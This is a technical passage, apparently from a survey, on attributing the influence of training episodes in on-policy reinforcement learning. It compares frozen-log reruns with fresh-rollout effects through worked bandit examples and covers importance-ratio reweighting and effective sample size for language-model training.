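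If the learner then pulls left, it wins, and the update adds $1.5/p$ to the log-odds, where $p$ is its current probability of pulling left. That is 3 for the original learner and 6 for the altered one. If it pulls right and wins, the update subtracts $1.5/(1-p)$, which is 3 for the original learner and 2 for the altered one. If it pulls right and wins nothing, the learner doesn't change.

| Second episode | Chance, original learner | Final value, original learner | Chance, without episode 1 | Final value, without episode 1 | Frozen-history effect |
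|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, paid | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.250 | 0.993 | +0.040 |
| Right, paid | 0.475 | 0.047 | 0.7125 | 0.043 | −0.004 |
| Right, no payout | 0.025 | 0.500 | 0.0375 | 0.250 | −0.250 |
| Average | | 0.511 | | 0.288 | +0.012 |

Each average uses the chances for its own learner, and the last column uses those of the original learner. With fresh rollouts, removing the first episode lowers the expected final probability of pulling left from 0.511 to 0.288, an effect of −0.223. Winning on the left lever therefore made the learner favour it more, as expected. With the logs frozen, removal raises the probability by 0.012 on average, which suggests that the win made the learner favour the left lever slightly less. The difference between the two effects, −0.235, comes from the change in what the learner pulls in round two.

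The derivatives show the same reversal, with signs opposite to those for removal. Increasing the weight raises the learner's probability of pulling left in round two at a rate of 0.275. The next table shows the effect on each continuation.

| Second episode | Chance | Rate of change of the chance | Final value | Frozen-history derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, paid | 0.500 | +0.275 | 0.953 | −0.025 |
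| Right, paid | 0.475 | −0.261 | 0.047 | −0.025 |
| Right, no payout | 0.025 | −0.014 | 0.500 | +0.275 |

Averaging the last column, weighted by the chances, gives an expected frozen-history derivative of −0.017. Multiplying each rate of change by the final value and adding the results gives the sampling term, +0.242. The fresh-rollout derivative is the sum of the two, +0.225.

The centred form shows where the 0.242 comes from. After the first update, the learner's probability of pulling left is 0.5, so we subtract 0.5 from each final value. The first continuation contributes $0.275 \times 0.453$, or about 0.124, because a good outcome for the target has become more likely. The second contributes about 0.118, because a bad outcome has become less likely. The third contributes nothing, because a pull without a payout leaves the learner at 0.5.

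### Why the frozen log gives the opposite sign

The reversal comes from dividing the update by the probability of the pull. This importance weighting gives a rare action a larger update when it occurs, to compensate for how seldom the learner tries it. In this bandit, the larger update exactly offsets the lower frequency, so the average push in round two is the same for both learners. It is $0.5 \times 3 - 0.475 \times 3 = 0.075$ for the original learner and $0.25 \times 6 - 0.7125 \times 2 = 0.075$ for the altered one.

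Rerunning training on a frozen log captures the change in the size of the learner's update but not the change in how often it pulls left. When the log records a win on the left, the altered learner starts round two with log-odds lower by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, but its update is larger by 3, so it ends with a stronger preference for left than the original learner. In a live second round, the altered learner would have pulled left only half as often as the original.

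The imbalance is especially clear when the target is measured in log-odds. Removing the first episode lowers the expected final log-odds by exactly $\ln 3$ with fresh rollouts, because the average push is the same with or without that episode. If the logs are frozen, removing it raises the final log-odds by 0.88 on average.

The derivative on a single log reverses for the same reason. On a log with a win on the left, the final log-odds are

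$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1.5}{p}$$

At $p = 1/2$, a small increase in $p$ raises the first term at a rate of 4 and lowers the second at a rate of 6, so the final preference for left falls as the starting preference rises. A win on the right gives the same rates, because a stronger preference for left makes a pull on the right rarer and its update larger. If the second step size were below 1, the first rate would be larger and there would be no reversal in either log.

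If the second pull earns no reward, the starting preference carries over unchanged, which works against the reversal. So with these step sizes, the average derivative reverses only if the right lever gives a reward more than about 83 per cent of the time, and the average effect of removing the episode entirely reverses only above about 85 per cent.

The theorem proves that the signs can differ, but this example depends on a particular update rule and very large steps. One win in round two moves the original learner from 50 to 95 per cent. With the same step size, the plain policy-gradient update would shrink the gap in log-odds between the two learners without changing its sign, because the factor given earlier would be $1 - 1.5 \times 0.25 = 0.625$ instead of −0.5. The frozen-history derivative would then be positive on all three logs.

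If the rerun divides by the logged probability of the second pull, 1/2, instead of recomputing it, removal has a negative effect on all three logs. The average effect is then −0.062, which has the same sign as the fresh-rollout effect but is less than a third of its size. A sign reversal like Rege's can therefore depend on how the rerun handles probabilities, which is one of the choices that anyone publishing a frozen-history effect should declare.

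Rege explains Theorem 4 with an example that can't occur under the paper's own update rule. In the example, a learner pulls the worse lever, wins nothing, and so shifts towards the better one. Removing this episode seems to improve the final model on the fixed log, but with fresh rollouts the learner loses a useful correction. The paper's rule multiplies each step by the reward, so an episode with zero reward changes nothing, whatever its weight, and its frozen-history and fresh-rollout effects are both exactly zero. The proof instead uses a win on the better lever. Learning from failure requires a rule that compares rewards with a baseline, as GRPO does when it gives wrong answers negative advantages. Such a rule might allow the same kind of reversal, but Theorem 4 doesn't prove it.

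### One log and the average over logs

The theorem is about the frozen-history effect averaged over all the ways the run might have continued, but a training run produces only one log. In the example, removing the episode has an average effect of +0.012, but no single log gives that value. Half of the runs that begin with this first episode produce a log with an effect of +0.040. Most of the others give −0.004, and one run in forty gives −0.250, which happens to be close to the fresh-rollout effect.

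Rege concludes from Theorem 4 that if the average frozen-history derivative is negative, the derivative must be negative on at least one possible log, so the reversal can occur on a log that someone actually has. In the example, the derivative is negative on two of the three logs, which account for 97.5 per cent of runs. Removing the episode outright reverses the sign on only one log, which accounts for 50 per cent of runs.

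The two counts differ because the derivative is a poor predictor of the effect of removing the episode on the log "right, paid". It predicts an effect of +0.025, but the actual effect is −0.004. As the probability of pulling left at the start of round two falls from 0.5, the final probability on this log rises until that starting probability reaches 0.4, then falls. Removing the episode lowers the starting probability to 0.25.

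Averaging over more logs doesn't recover the fresh-rollout effect. If someone repeated the second round many times with the original learner, reran training on each log without the first episode, and averaged the results, the average would converge to +0.012, whereas the fresh-rollout effect is −0.223. Averaging reduces the effect of variation between continuations, but every log still comes from a learner that trained on the first episode.

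Single runs can also mislead in a fresh-rollout comparison. Liu and colleagues define RL-LOO as the difference between the final model of an altered run and the final model of the original run. If the bandit's original log was "left, paid" twice, its final value was 0.953. The average without the first episode is 0.288, a difference of −0.664. But repeating round two with nothing removed also gives a lower average, 0.511, so about two-thirds of the apparent effect is due to the luck of the original second pull. This error is the same for every episode in a given round, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Measuring the size of an effect requires averaging over repeated runs both with and without the episode.

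## When the omission is small and when it is not

Rege's bandit proves that the sampling term can outweigh the rest of an episode's influence, but not that it usually does. Hu and colleagues warn that scores that ignore an episode's effect on later data would be far from the true effect, and that the errors may compound exponentially over rounds. They give this as a reason for staying within a single round, but neither prove nor measure it. Liu and colleagues argue, with a theorem and experiments, that the sampling term is usually a small correction. These claims are compatible because the term's size depends on the learning rate, the length of the run and the environment.

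### Three factors that multiply

The sampling term is a sum of contributions from the later rounds. Rege bounds each contribution by the product of three factors:

- how far the change in the episode's weight has shifted the learner by that round
- how strongly the data respond to a shift in the learner
- how much the run's expected outcome depends on what happens in that round.

If any of the three is zero, the round contributes nothing. The sign reversal in the two-round bandit needed all three to be large.

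To see how the contributions add up, suppose that the limits are the same in every round. Let $\delta_0$ be the initial shift and $\rho$ the most by which one round can multiply it. Let $\kappa$ be the most probability that can move between outcomes per unit of shift, and $\omega$ the largest difference in expected final value between two outcomes of a round. With $n$ later rounds, the bound is

$$|\text{sampling term}| \;\le\; \delta_0\,\kappa\,\omega\,\big(1+\rho+\rho^2+\dots+\rho^{\,n-1}\big)$$

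Over 50 rounds, the sum in brackets is about 10 if $\rho$ is 0.9, 50 if $\rho$ is 1, and about 1,160 if $\rho$ is 1.1. The exponential growth that Hu and colleagues fear can therefore occur when updates widen the gap between the original and altered learners, as updates on negative advantages can.

However, the frozen-history effect depends on the same gap. If updates enlarge the gap, both parts of the influence can grow, and the share left out by rerunning on a frozen log may stay about the same. If updates shrink the gap, the frozen-history effect fades, and the sampling term can become the larger part without having grown much.

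### Small steps and long runs

Rege's Theorem 5 covers the two-lever bandit when the learner takes small steps. Suppose that its probability of pulling left always stays between $c$ and $1-c$, and that the step size $\eta$ is at most $c/(1-c)$. No later update can then enlarge the gap in log-odds. If the target function changes no faster than the probability itself, the fresh-rollout derivative and the average frozen-history derivative differ by at most

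$$\frac{n}{16c^3}\;\eta\;\cdot n\eta \;=\; \frac{n^2\eta^2}{16c^3}$$

For comparison, the episode's largest possible effect on the probability along a fixed log is $\eta/(4c)$. The omission shrinks with the square of the step size and the effect only in proportion to it, so for a fixed number of rounds, a small enough step makes the omission negligible. How small the step has to be depends heavily on the other two numbers:

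| Step size | Later rounds | Probability stays between | Bound on the omission | Largest possible effect on a fixed log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.0004 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.0016 | 0.001 |
| 0.0005 | 20 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.00625 | 0.0025 |

With ten later rounds and probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75, the omission is at most 40 per cent of the largest possible effect. This bound guarantees the right sign for an episode with a large effect, but not for one whose effect is below 0.0004. With probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, the bound is two and a half times the largest possible effect, so it cannot guarantee the sign for any episode. Language models routinely give tokens probabilities far below 0.1, so a bound of this form would be of little use for them.

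Halving the step size doesn't help if training then takes twice as many rounds, because the bound stays at 0.0004 while the largest possible effect falls to 0.0005.

The number of rounds appears twice in the bound because a longer run has more pulls that can respond to the change and more time for outcomes to diverge. The proof assumes the worst case for both in every round. In an actual run the pulls are random, so many of their contributions cancel.

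A simple case shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose that both levers always pay and the target function is the final log-odds of pulling left. With fresh rollouts, the average push in each later round is zero whatever the learner's current preference, so the episode's effect on the expected log-odds never fades. On a frozen log, each later round multiplies the gap by $1-\eta$ on average. The average frozen-history derivative is therefore a share $(1-\eta)^n$ of the fresh-rollout derivative:

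| Step size | Later rounds | Share captured by the frozen log |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 99% |
| 0.001 | 100 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 37% |

After ten rounds, rerunning training on the frozen log misses only 1 per cent of the episode's effect. The missed share depends almost entirely on the learning rate multiplied by the number of rounds, which is roughly how much the learner has learned since the episode. The omission can therefore still be large for an early episode in a long run, even when the learning rate is small.

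The shares would be higher under the plain policy-gradient update, which doesn't divide by the probability of the pull. With a step size of 0.001, the frozen log would still capture at least 78 per cent after 1,000 rounds. The example is also unusual because neither lever is better, so nothing in live training makes the original and altered learners converge again. If both learners eventually settled on the same good policy, the fresh-rollout effect on their behaviour would fade too.

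### A theorem that needs a decaying learning rate

Liu and colleagues compare the two effects by writing the sampling correction given earlier as a matrix. The $j$-th update of a later round then changes the gap $\delta$ between the altered and original parameters according to

$$\delta \leftarrow A_j\,\delta + B_j\,\delta_{\text{start}}$$

Here $A_j$ is the factor from the product formula for a frozen log, and the sampling matrix $B_j$ converts the gap at the start of the round into a change in the update.

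On a frozen log, a whole round of $M$ updates multiplies the gap by $A = A_M\cdots A_1$. With the sampling term, the round multiplies it by

$$C = A + \sum_{q=1}^{M} A_M\cdots A_{q+1}\,B_q$$

Each term in the sum is the change that sampling makes at one update, carried through the rest of the round.

Theorem 3.1 bounds the difference between the products of these matrices over $H$ later rounds, numbered from 1:

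$$\big\lVert C_H\cdots C_1 - A_H\cdots A_1\big\rVert \;\le\; \big(e^{\alpha}H^{\alpha}-1\big)\,\lVert A_H\rVert\cdots\lVert A_1\rVert, \qquad \alpha = \frac{G\sqrt{L_{\max}}\;\eta_0}{(1-\eta_0\Lambda)^2}$$

The double bars denote the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any gap. $G$ is the largest gradient, $\Lambda$ the largest curvature, and $\sqrt{L_{\max}}$ measures how sensitive the data's probabilities are to the parameters. When $\alpha$ is small, the bracket is close to $\alpha(1+\log H)$, so it grows very slowly with the number of rounds.

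This slow growth depends on the assumption that the learning rate equals $\eta_0/(Mh)$ in the $h$-th round after the removal. By the tenth round, the learning rate is a tenth of what it was in the first. Sampling can then increase the effect by at most a fraction $\alpha/h$ in round $h$, and the sum $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1H$ grows logarithmically with $H$.

Liu and colleagues derive the theorem from a more general bound that does not assume a decaying learning rate. If sampling can add a proportion $\rho_h$ in round $h$, the bracket becomes $(1+\rho_1)\cdots(1+\rho_H)-1$. With a constant learning rate, the proportion is the same in every round, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The table compares decaying and constant learning rates when sampling can add about a tenth in the first round.

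| Later rounds | Bracket with the decaying rate | Bracket with a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 1.59 |
| 50 | 0.63 | 116 |

The theorem is therefore compatible with the warning about compounding errors. It describes a learning-rate schedule that keeps errors from compounding, and the general bound permits exponential growth without such a schedule. The errors may grow more slowly than that, since an upper bound can be far too high. But Liu and colleagues list a single learning rate for each of their control environments, so we can conclude little about those runs from the theorem.

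The theorem also requires $\eta_0\Lambda$ to be below 1. In Ant, it is at least 4.8 even if only one later round counts, by the same calculation as for the straight-line error.

Even when its conditions hold, the theorem compares the sampling term with the most that the frozen updates could amplify any gap. If a particular record shifted the parameters in a direction where later updates shrink the shift almost to nothing, the bound could be small relative to that maximum and still be many times the record's own frozen-history effect.

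### Tests with fresh rollouts

Liu and colleagues computed their estimates with and without the sampling matrix and compared both with the results of retraining that generated new rollouts. For Ant and HalfCheetah, they used the two-round tests described earlier, removing subsets of 4,096 records. They compared the sum of each subset's scores with the average effect of removing it over 32 reruns. For FrozenLake, they removed records individually and estimated the effects from 256 retraining runs.

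The table shows the correlations with their standard errors. The correlations are computed on rankings for the two robots and on the values themselves for FrozenLake.

| Estimate | Ant | HalfCheetah | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the sampling term | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 | 0.687 ± 0.041 |
| Without the sampling term | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 | 0.461 ± 0.161 |
| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 | 0.538 ± 0.165 |

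In the two robot tasks, Ant and HalfCheetah, including the sampling term made almost no difference, whether Liu and colleagues compared rankings or values. Comparing values gave 0.180 and 0.179 for Ant, and 0.267 and 0.266 for HalfCheetah. This suggests that the estimated sampling term barely changed the scores.

That is weaker than showing that the real sampling effect was small, because both rows come from estimates that predict the measured effects poorly. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation between subsets. Some of the rest may be noise left after 32 reruns, but some may be influence that neither version captures. The sampling matrix also ignores changes in which situations the policy reaches. For a walking robot, those changes could account for much of the difference between two policies' data.

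The tests also ran for only two rounds, so the sampling term had little opportunity to matter. A record from the first round could affect only one later batch of rollouts, and a record from the second could affect none. The main experiments in the same environments ran for 500 rounds. If the omission grows with the amount of learning after the episode, as it does in the bandit, a two-round test would detect very little of it.

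Each removed subset was also as large as a full round of data in the main experiments. Removing that many records can change the policy far more than removing one, and the sum of their individual scores may not predict the change. This could be one reason the correlations are so low. Because the tests removed large subsets, they are not direct evidence about single episodes.

In FrozenLake, by contrast, including the sampling term raised the correlation from 0.461 to 0.687. But the lower figure has a standard error of 0.161, and if the two errors were independent, the difference would be only about 1.4 times its own standard error. TracIn also scored higher than the version without the sampling term, although it ignores both later updates and later sampling. That ordering is probably noise, so the other differences are harder to trust. The result is a reason to test the sampling term in more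 environments, but it doesn't establish how much the term matters in FrozenLake.

Liu and colleagues measured several quantities that might explain why the environments differ. The table also lists the optimiser and the strength of the KL penalty from their main experiments.

| | FrozenLake | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest curvature, Λ | 1.3 | 65 | 2,400 |
| Sensitivity of the data, √L | 2.4 | 12.0 | 12.2 |
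| Learning rate, η | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| η√L/Λ | 0.0092 | 0.000018 | 0.0000005 |
| Optimiser | SGD | Adam | Adam |
| KL penalty | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The ratio $\eta\sqrt{L}/\Lambda$ serves as a diagnostic for the sampling term. It is about 18,000 times as large in FrozenLake as in Ant, which fits the finding that the term helped only in FrozenLake. However, the ratio doesn't come from Theorem 3.1. Greater curvature lowers the ratio but raises the theorem's upper bound on the sampling term.

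Most of the contrast comes from dividing by the curvature. The product $\eta\sqrt{L}$, which is closer to the size of the sampling matrix, is about ten times larger in FrozenLake (0.012) than in either robot task (about 0.0012). This comparison is also rough, because Adam rescales gradients, so its learning rate is not directly comparable to SGD's. The KL penalty also contributes to the measured curvature, so part of the contrast reflects how the experimenters configured training. The three environments differ in too many ways to tell which difference made the sampling term useful.

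A more direct test would measure the omission itself by retraining without the same records, once on the frozen log and once with fresh rollouts, and comparing the effects. Liu and colleagues ran both kinds of retraining, but used each to check estimates and didn't compare the two measured effects. They conclude that the sampling term is often smaller than the optimisation term in the settings they studied, but that this need not hold everywhere. They describe when the sampling term dominates as an open question.

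Other evidence comes from meta-gradient methods, which tune the settings of a reinforcement learning algorithm by differentiating through its updates. Like an episode, these settings affect both the updates and the data that later policies collect. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) report in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* that most of these algorithms, including some that work well in practice, leave out the sampling term. When they included the term in methods that look only a limited number of updates ahead, training reached better solutions, even though the term didn't always reduce the gradient's bias.

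Including the sampling term also made the gradient noisier. In the general formula that Vuorio and colleagues study, a later reward depends on every earlier episode that helped to train the policy, so the term involves the probability of each whole batch. Its noise therefore grows with the number of episodes per batch, whereas larger batches normally reduce noise. An algorithm can do better without the term even when the sampling effect is real, because the added noise may do more harm than leaving the effect out. So good results from a method that freezes the data don't prove that the sampling effect is small.

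### Letting the data respond for a limited number of rounds

Rege defines a series of intermediate effects between freezing all later data and letting all of it respond. In these, the data respond to the removal for the next $L$ rounds and then stop responding. During those rounds, the altered learner generates its own episodes. Afterwards, the episodes come from the policy that the original learner would have had after the same history, with the removed episode still in its training. The altered learner continues to train on those episodes until the end of the run.

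Let $\xi_t$ be the expected contribution of round $t$ to the sampling term of episode $k$. The $L$-round influence and its error are then

$$I_k^{(L)} = \mathbb{E}\big[I_k \mid z_1,\dots,z_k\big] + \sum_{t=k+1}^{k+L}\xi_t, \qquad I_k^{\text{fresh}} - I_k^{(L)} = \sum_{t=k+L+1}^{T}\xi_t$$

When $L=0$, this is the frozen-history derivative averaged over the possible logs. When $L$ covers all the remaining rounds, it is the fresh-rollout derivative. For values in between, the error is the sum of the contributions from the rounds in which the data no longer respond.

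How many rounds a measurement covers is separate from how long the data respond to the omission. The replay-LOO in *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* follows a record's effect through several rounds of updates, but always on fixed rollouts, so it counts as $L=0$. The two-round tests in Ant and HalfCheetah, by contrast, let the data respond fully but contain only the first contribution, $\xi_{k+1}$.

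Increasing $L$ can recover most of the fresh-rollout derivative in the bandit where both levers always give a reward. With a step size of 0.1 and 50 later rounds, the frozen log captures 0.5 per cent of that derivative. This rises to about 10 per cent when the data respond for one round, 66 per cent for ten rounds, and 91 per cent for 22 rounds. The early rounds contribute most because the gap along a frozen log shrinks by a tenth each round, so later data have less to respond to.

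Rege proposes choosing the smallest $L$ for which the bound on the remaining contributions falls below an acceptable error. With the three-factor bound and 50 later rounds, the window has to cover 22 rounds to reduce the remainder to a tenth of the total if each round multiplies the gap by 0.9, 45 if the gap stays the same size, and 49 if each round multiplies it by 1.1. A short window is therefore a safe approximation only if later training shrinks the gap, or if the gap soon stops affecting the data for some other reason. Otherwise, the rounds outside the window may contribute at least as much as those inside it.

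## Whether the log can supply the missing effect

The sampling term depends on what an altered learner would have done in later rounds, but the log records what the original learner did. In general, no number of frozen reruns can make up for this. The log is enough in principle if the learner affects later data only through action probabilities that we can compute. Even then, one training run is usually far too small a sample to estimate the effect.

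### Two environments with identical reruns

Rege's Theorem 2 states that even far more information than any log contains doesn't determine the fresh-rollout effect. This information consists of how likely the original learner was to generate each possible continuation, and the results of rerunning training on every continuation with every possible weight on the episode in question.

The proof uses a two-round example in which the learner's state is a single number, $\theta$, which starts at 0. The first item is always the same, and its update sets $\theta$ to $w-1$, where $w$ is the item's weight. So $\theta$ stays at 0 in the original run and becomes −1 if we remove the item. In the second round, the environment returns 1 with probability

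$$\sigma(\gamma\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma\theta}}$$

and 0 otherwise. The learner then sets $\theta$ to the number it received, and the target function is this final $\theta$. The constant $\gamma$ describes how strongly the environment responds to the learner. The table compares two values of it.

| | γ = 2 | γ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a 1, original learner | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Final value on a log that ends in 1, for any weight | 1 | 1 |
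| Final value on a log that ends in 0, for any weight | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen-history effect on either log | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of a 1 without the first item | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Fresh-rollout effect of removal | −0.381 | +0.381 |

The frozen reruns are the same in both environments, but the fresh-rollout derivative, $\gamma/4$, is +0.5 in one and −0.5 in the other. Changing $\gamma$ could give this derivative any value without changing the reruns. Repeating the original run wouldn't distinguish the environments either, because $\gamma$ has no effect while $\theta$ is 0.

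This is an extreme case, because the second update erases everything the learner had learned before. But it shows that no general formula can calculate a fresh-rollout effect from frozen reruns alone. The calculation also requires information about how the probabilities of later data change when the learner changes.

### Reweighting the logged continuations

That information is available if the changing probabilities are the learner's own. Anyone with the parameters of a policy can compute how likely it was to take a given action. Theorem 3 applies when each item consists of a context $x$ (such as a prompt), an action $a$ and a reward $r$, and the learner's parameters directly affect only the action. The probability of item $t$, given the log before it, is then

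$$D_t(x_t)\;\pi_{\theta_t}(a_t\mid x_t)\;P_t(r_t\mid x_t,a_t)$$

where $D_t$ describes how the environment chooses contexts and $P_t$ how it gives rewards. Both may depend on anything already in the log.

Let $\theta'_t$ be the altered learner's parameters after the same logged items. Dividing the altered learner's probability of a continuation by the original learner's gives

$$\frac{Q_0(c)}{Q_1(c)} = \prod_{t>k}\frac{D_t(x_t)\;\pi_{\theta'_t}(a_t\mid x_t)\;P_t(r_t\mid x_t,a_t)}{D_t(x_t)\;\pi_{\theta_t}(a_t\mid x_t)\;P_t(r_t\mid x_t,a_t)}$$

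$$\phantom{\frac{Q_0(c)}{Q_1(c)}} = \prod_{t>k}\frac{\pi_{\theta'_t}(a_t\mid x_t)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(a_t\mid x_t)} \;=:\; \Lambda(c)$$

The environment's terms cancel, so we don't need to know them. The expected outcome without the episode becomes an average over continuations from the original learner:

$$\Psi(0) = \sum_c Q_0(c)\,G_0(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Lambda(c)\,G_0(c)\big]$$

A frozen rerun produces the outcome $G_0(c)$ and passes through the parameters $\theta'_t$, so one rerun is enough to compute $\Lambda(c)\,G_0(c)$ for the continuation in the log.

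In the bandit with the sign reversal, the altered learner pulls left half as often as the original and right one and a half times as often. Reweighting the frozen reruns gives:

| Second episode | Chance, original learner | Ratio Λ | Final value in the rerun | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, paid | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.496 |
| Right, paid | 0.475 | 1.5 | 0.043 | 0.065 |
| Right, no payout | 0.025 | 1.5 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
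| Average | | | | 0.288 |

This is the altered learner's true expected outcome, so reweighting recovers the fresh-rollout effect with its correct sign.

The identity requires the original learner to have had some chance of generating anything the altered learner might generate. Where this fails, the data can at best narrow the answer to a range, and only with further assumptions (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026, *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*). A language model usually gives every token some probability, but always choosing the likeliest token, or excluding unlikely ones from sampling, reduces the probability of some outputs to zero.

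The target function must also be computable from the available information. Computing the probability of a particular answer requires only the final model, but computing expected reward also requires knowing how the environment gives rewards.

### Which training runs meet the condition

Reinforcement learning for language models meets the condition when prompts come from a fixed set and a fixed program grades the answers. A curriculum also meets it if the choice of questions depends only on logged results. For example, a rule that moves to harder questions after 80 per cent of the logged answers are right would choose the same question for both learners, given the same log. Human graders can also meet the condition if their standards change only in response to answers in the log.

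However, the log has to be complete, and *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) also requires that no unrecorded factors affect both actions and outcomes. If the log omits the groups of answers that methods such as DAPO discard, the ratio for the remaining answers is incomplete, because the chance of keeping a group also depends on the policy.

The recorded probabilities also need careful handling. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Stable Asynchrony* that the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same answer. They also describe systems that update the model while it is writing an answer, so that one answer comes from several versions of the policy. In those systems, the log has to record which version produced each token.

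A curriculum that uses the model's parameters directly can violate the condition. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents one example, CROPI, which periodically ranks all training questions by their gradients under the current policy and keeps the top tenth. Removing an episode could change the ranking. We could compute the altered learner's selection because the rule is known, but the log would contain no answers to questions that only the altered learner would select.

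People who respond to the model can also violate the condition. If users see its answers elsewhere and change what they ask, the next prompt depends on behaviour that the log doesn't record. The same problem arises when another model learns from interactions outside the log. Rege's Proposition 3 shows that such dependence can make the effect impossible to determine, even if we know the update rule and action probabilities. The proof reuses the example with $\gamma$ and treats the number from the environment as a reward or a prompt.

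### One run is one sample

Reweighting gives the right average over many runs of the original learner, but a log contains only one run. In the bandit, the estimate from a single log is $\Lambda G_0 - G_1$. Half of all runs would give an estimate of −0.456, and most of the others would give +0.017. The true effect is −0.223.

In longer runs, $\Lambda$ multiplies the ratios for all later tokens, and small differences accumulate. Huang and colleagues measure the result with the effective sample size, which for $n$ samples with weights $\Lambda_i$ is

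$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \Lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \Lambda_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ if all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 if one sample has nearly all the weight. Dividing it by $n$ gives the effective share of the samples.

Suppose that each of $N$ later tokens adds a variance of $v$ to the logarithm of $\Lambda$, that these contributions are uncorrelated, and that their sum is roughly normal. Because $\Lambda$ must average 1, the average of $\Lambda^2$ is $e^{Nv}$. The effective share over many runs is then about $e^{-Nv}$. With $v = 0.000001$, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.1 per cent in a token's probability, this gives:

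| Later tokens | Effective share |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00005 |
| 100,000,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

Chen and colleagues derive the same exponential growth in the average of $\Lambda^2$ for independent steps. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) that the number of samples needed is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Here, that divergence is $Nv/2$. This requires fewer training runs than the effective share implies, but still about $5\times10^{21}$ for a hundred million tokens.

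Real runs can be longer than this. In Zhu and colleagues' smallest setting, each step used eight answers to each of 128 questions. Each answer could be up to 2,048 tokens long, which gives up to 2.1 million tokens per step, so a thousand steps could produce about two billion. The effective share would then stay above a half only if removing the episode changed a typical token's probability by less than 0.002 per cent.

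The change might be that small, since one answer is a tiny part of a step and later updates may shrink the gap. A frozen rerun can measure it by computing both learners' probabilities for the logged tokens. If $Nv$ is tiny, a standard inequality implies that the fresh-rollout effect and the average frozen-history effect differ by at most about $\sqrt{Nv}/2$ times the range of possible outcomes. For a success rate between 0 and 1 and an $Nv$ of 0.0001, that is half a percentage point. The episode's frozen-history effect could be even smaller, and then the bound would not determine whether the fresh-rollout effect is positive or negative.

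Estimating the sampling term can take many runs even when the effective share is high. For small changes, the term is the covariance between the outcome and the logarithm of the ratio. If their correlation across runs is 0.01, it takes about 10,000 runs for the noise in the estimate to fall to the size of the term. Halving the episode's effect doesn't change this number, because it halves both the term and the noise.

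If we had many runs of the original learner that all continued from the same early log, we could reuse them to study every episode in that log. But for a single episode, it is simpler to train the altered learner several times with fresh rollouts, which also avoids the ratio.

Liu and colleagues' sampling correction treats each record separately, so it avoids the product over the whole run and can use the thousands of records in a single log. But it estimates how the average update would change, and their proof of its accuracy leaves out minibatch noise. It therefore doesn't capture every way a different random draw could change the rest of the run.

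### What variance control gives up

Training a language model on answers from an outdated policy causes a smaller version of this problem. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using answers from a policy up to ten updates old. Although they capped the ratios, the effective sample size still collapsed. The policy then changed abruptly, and its accuracy fell sharply.

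Their remedy lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, and subtracts from the rewards the baseline that minimises the variance of the update. On a long task with tools, it matched the best accuracy of training on fresh answers in about 42 hours instead of 105. A baseline could also help in measuring influence, but a lower learning rate would not, because it limits the damage from a noisy estimate without making the estimate more accurate.

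Other methods change the ratio. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) treats the product of token ratios as theoretically correct, but adds variance control and clipping limits that depend on length. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) analyses setting every ratio to 1. This removes the variance from the ratios, but the estimate then describes the policy that generated the data. Applying this to influence replaces $\mathbb{E}[\Lambda G_0 - G_1]$ with $\mathbb{E}[G_0 - G_1]$, the average frozen-history effect.

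*Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) tempers the ratios, making them more equal, to control the effective sample size. One way to temper them is to raise each ratio to a power $p$ between 0 and 1. A power of 1 gives the fresh-rollout effect, and a power of 0 gives the average frozen-history effect. If $Nv$ is 100, an effective share of one half requires a power of about 0.08, so most of the correction for sampling is lost.

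We can also leave out some ratios. Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, corrects each token's gradient using only the ratios up to that token. This correction is right in expectation and has less variance than one using the ratio for the whole answer. Similarly, multiplying ratios over only the first $L$ rounds after an episode estimates Rege's $L$-round effect, in which removing the episode changes the data only in those rounds. With the value of $v$ in the table, however, the effective share falls to 0.37 after a million tokens, and a single round may contain more than that.

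Another approach uses the ratio of how often two policies reach each situation, without multiplying ratios along the path that led there. In a simulation with five possible situations, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that the variance of these ratios rose only from 0.13 to 6.28 as the number of steps grew from 4 to 64, while the variance of the full product grew geometrically. This works because many paths lead to the same few situations. But in a training run, the situation includes all the model's parameters, and a run is unlikely to reach the same parameters twice.

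### CROPI's estimates from offline rollouts

CROPI uses saved rollouts to estimate influence, but only for the next update. Before training starts, the base model answers every question several times. CROPI later computes gradients from these answers at the current parameters, then scores each training question by how closely its gradient aligns with the average gradient for a set of validation questions.

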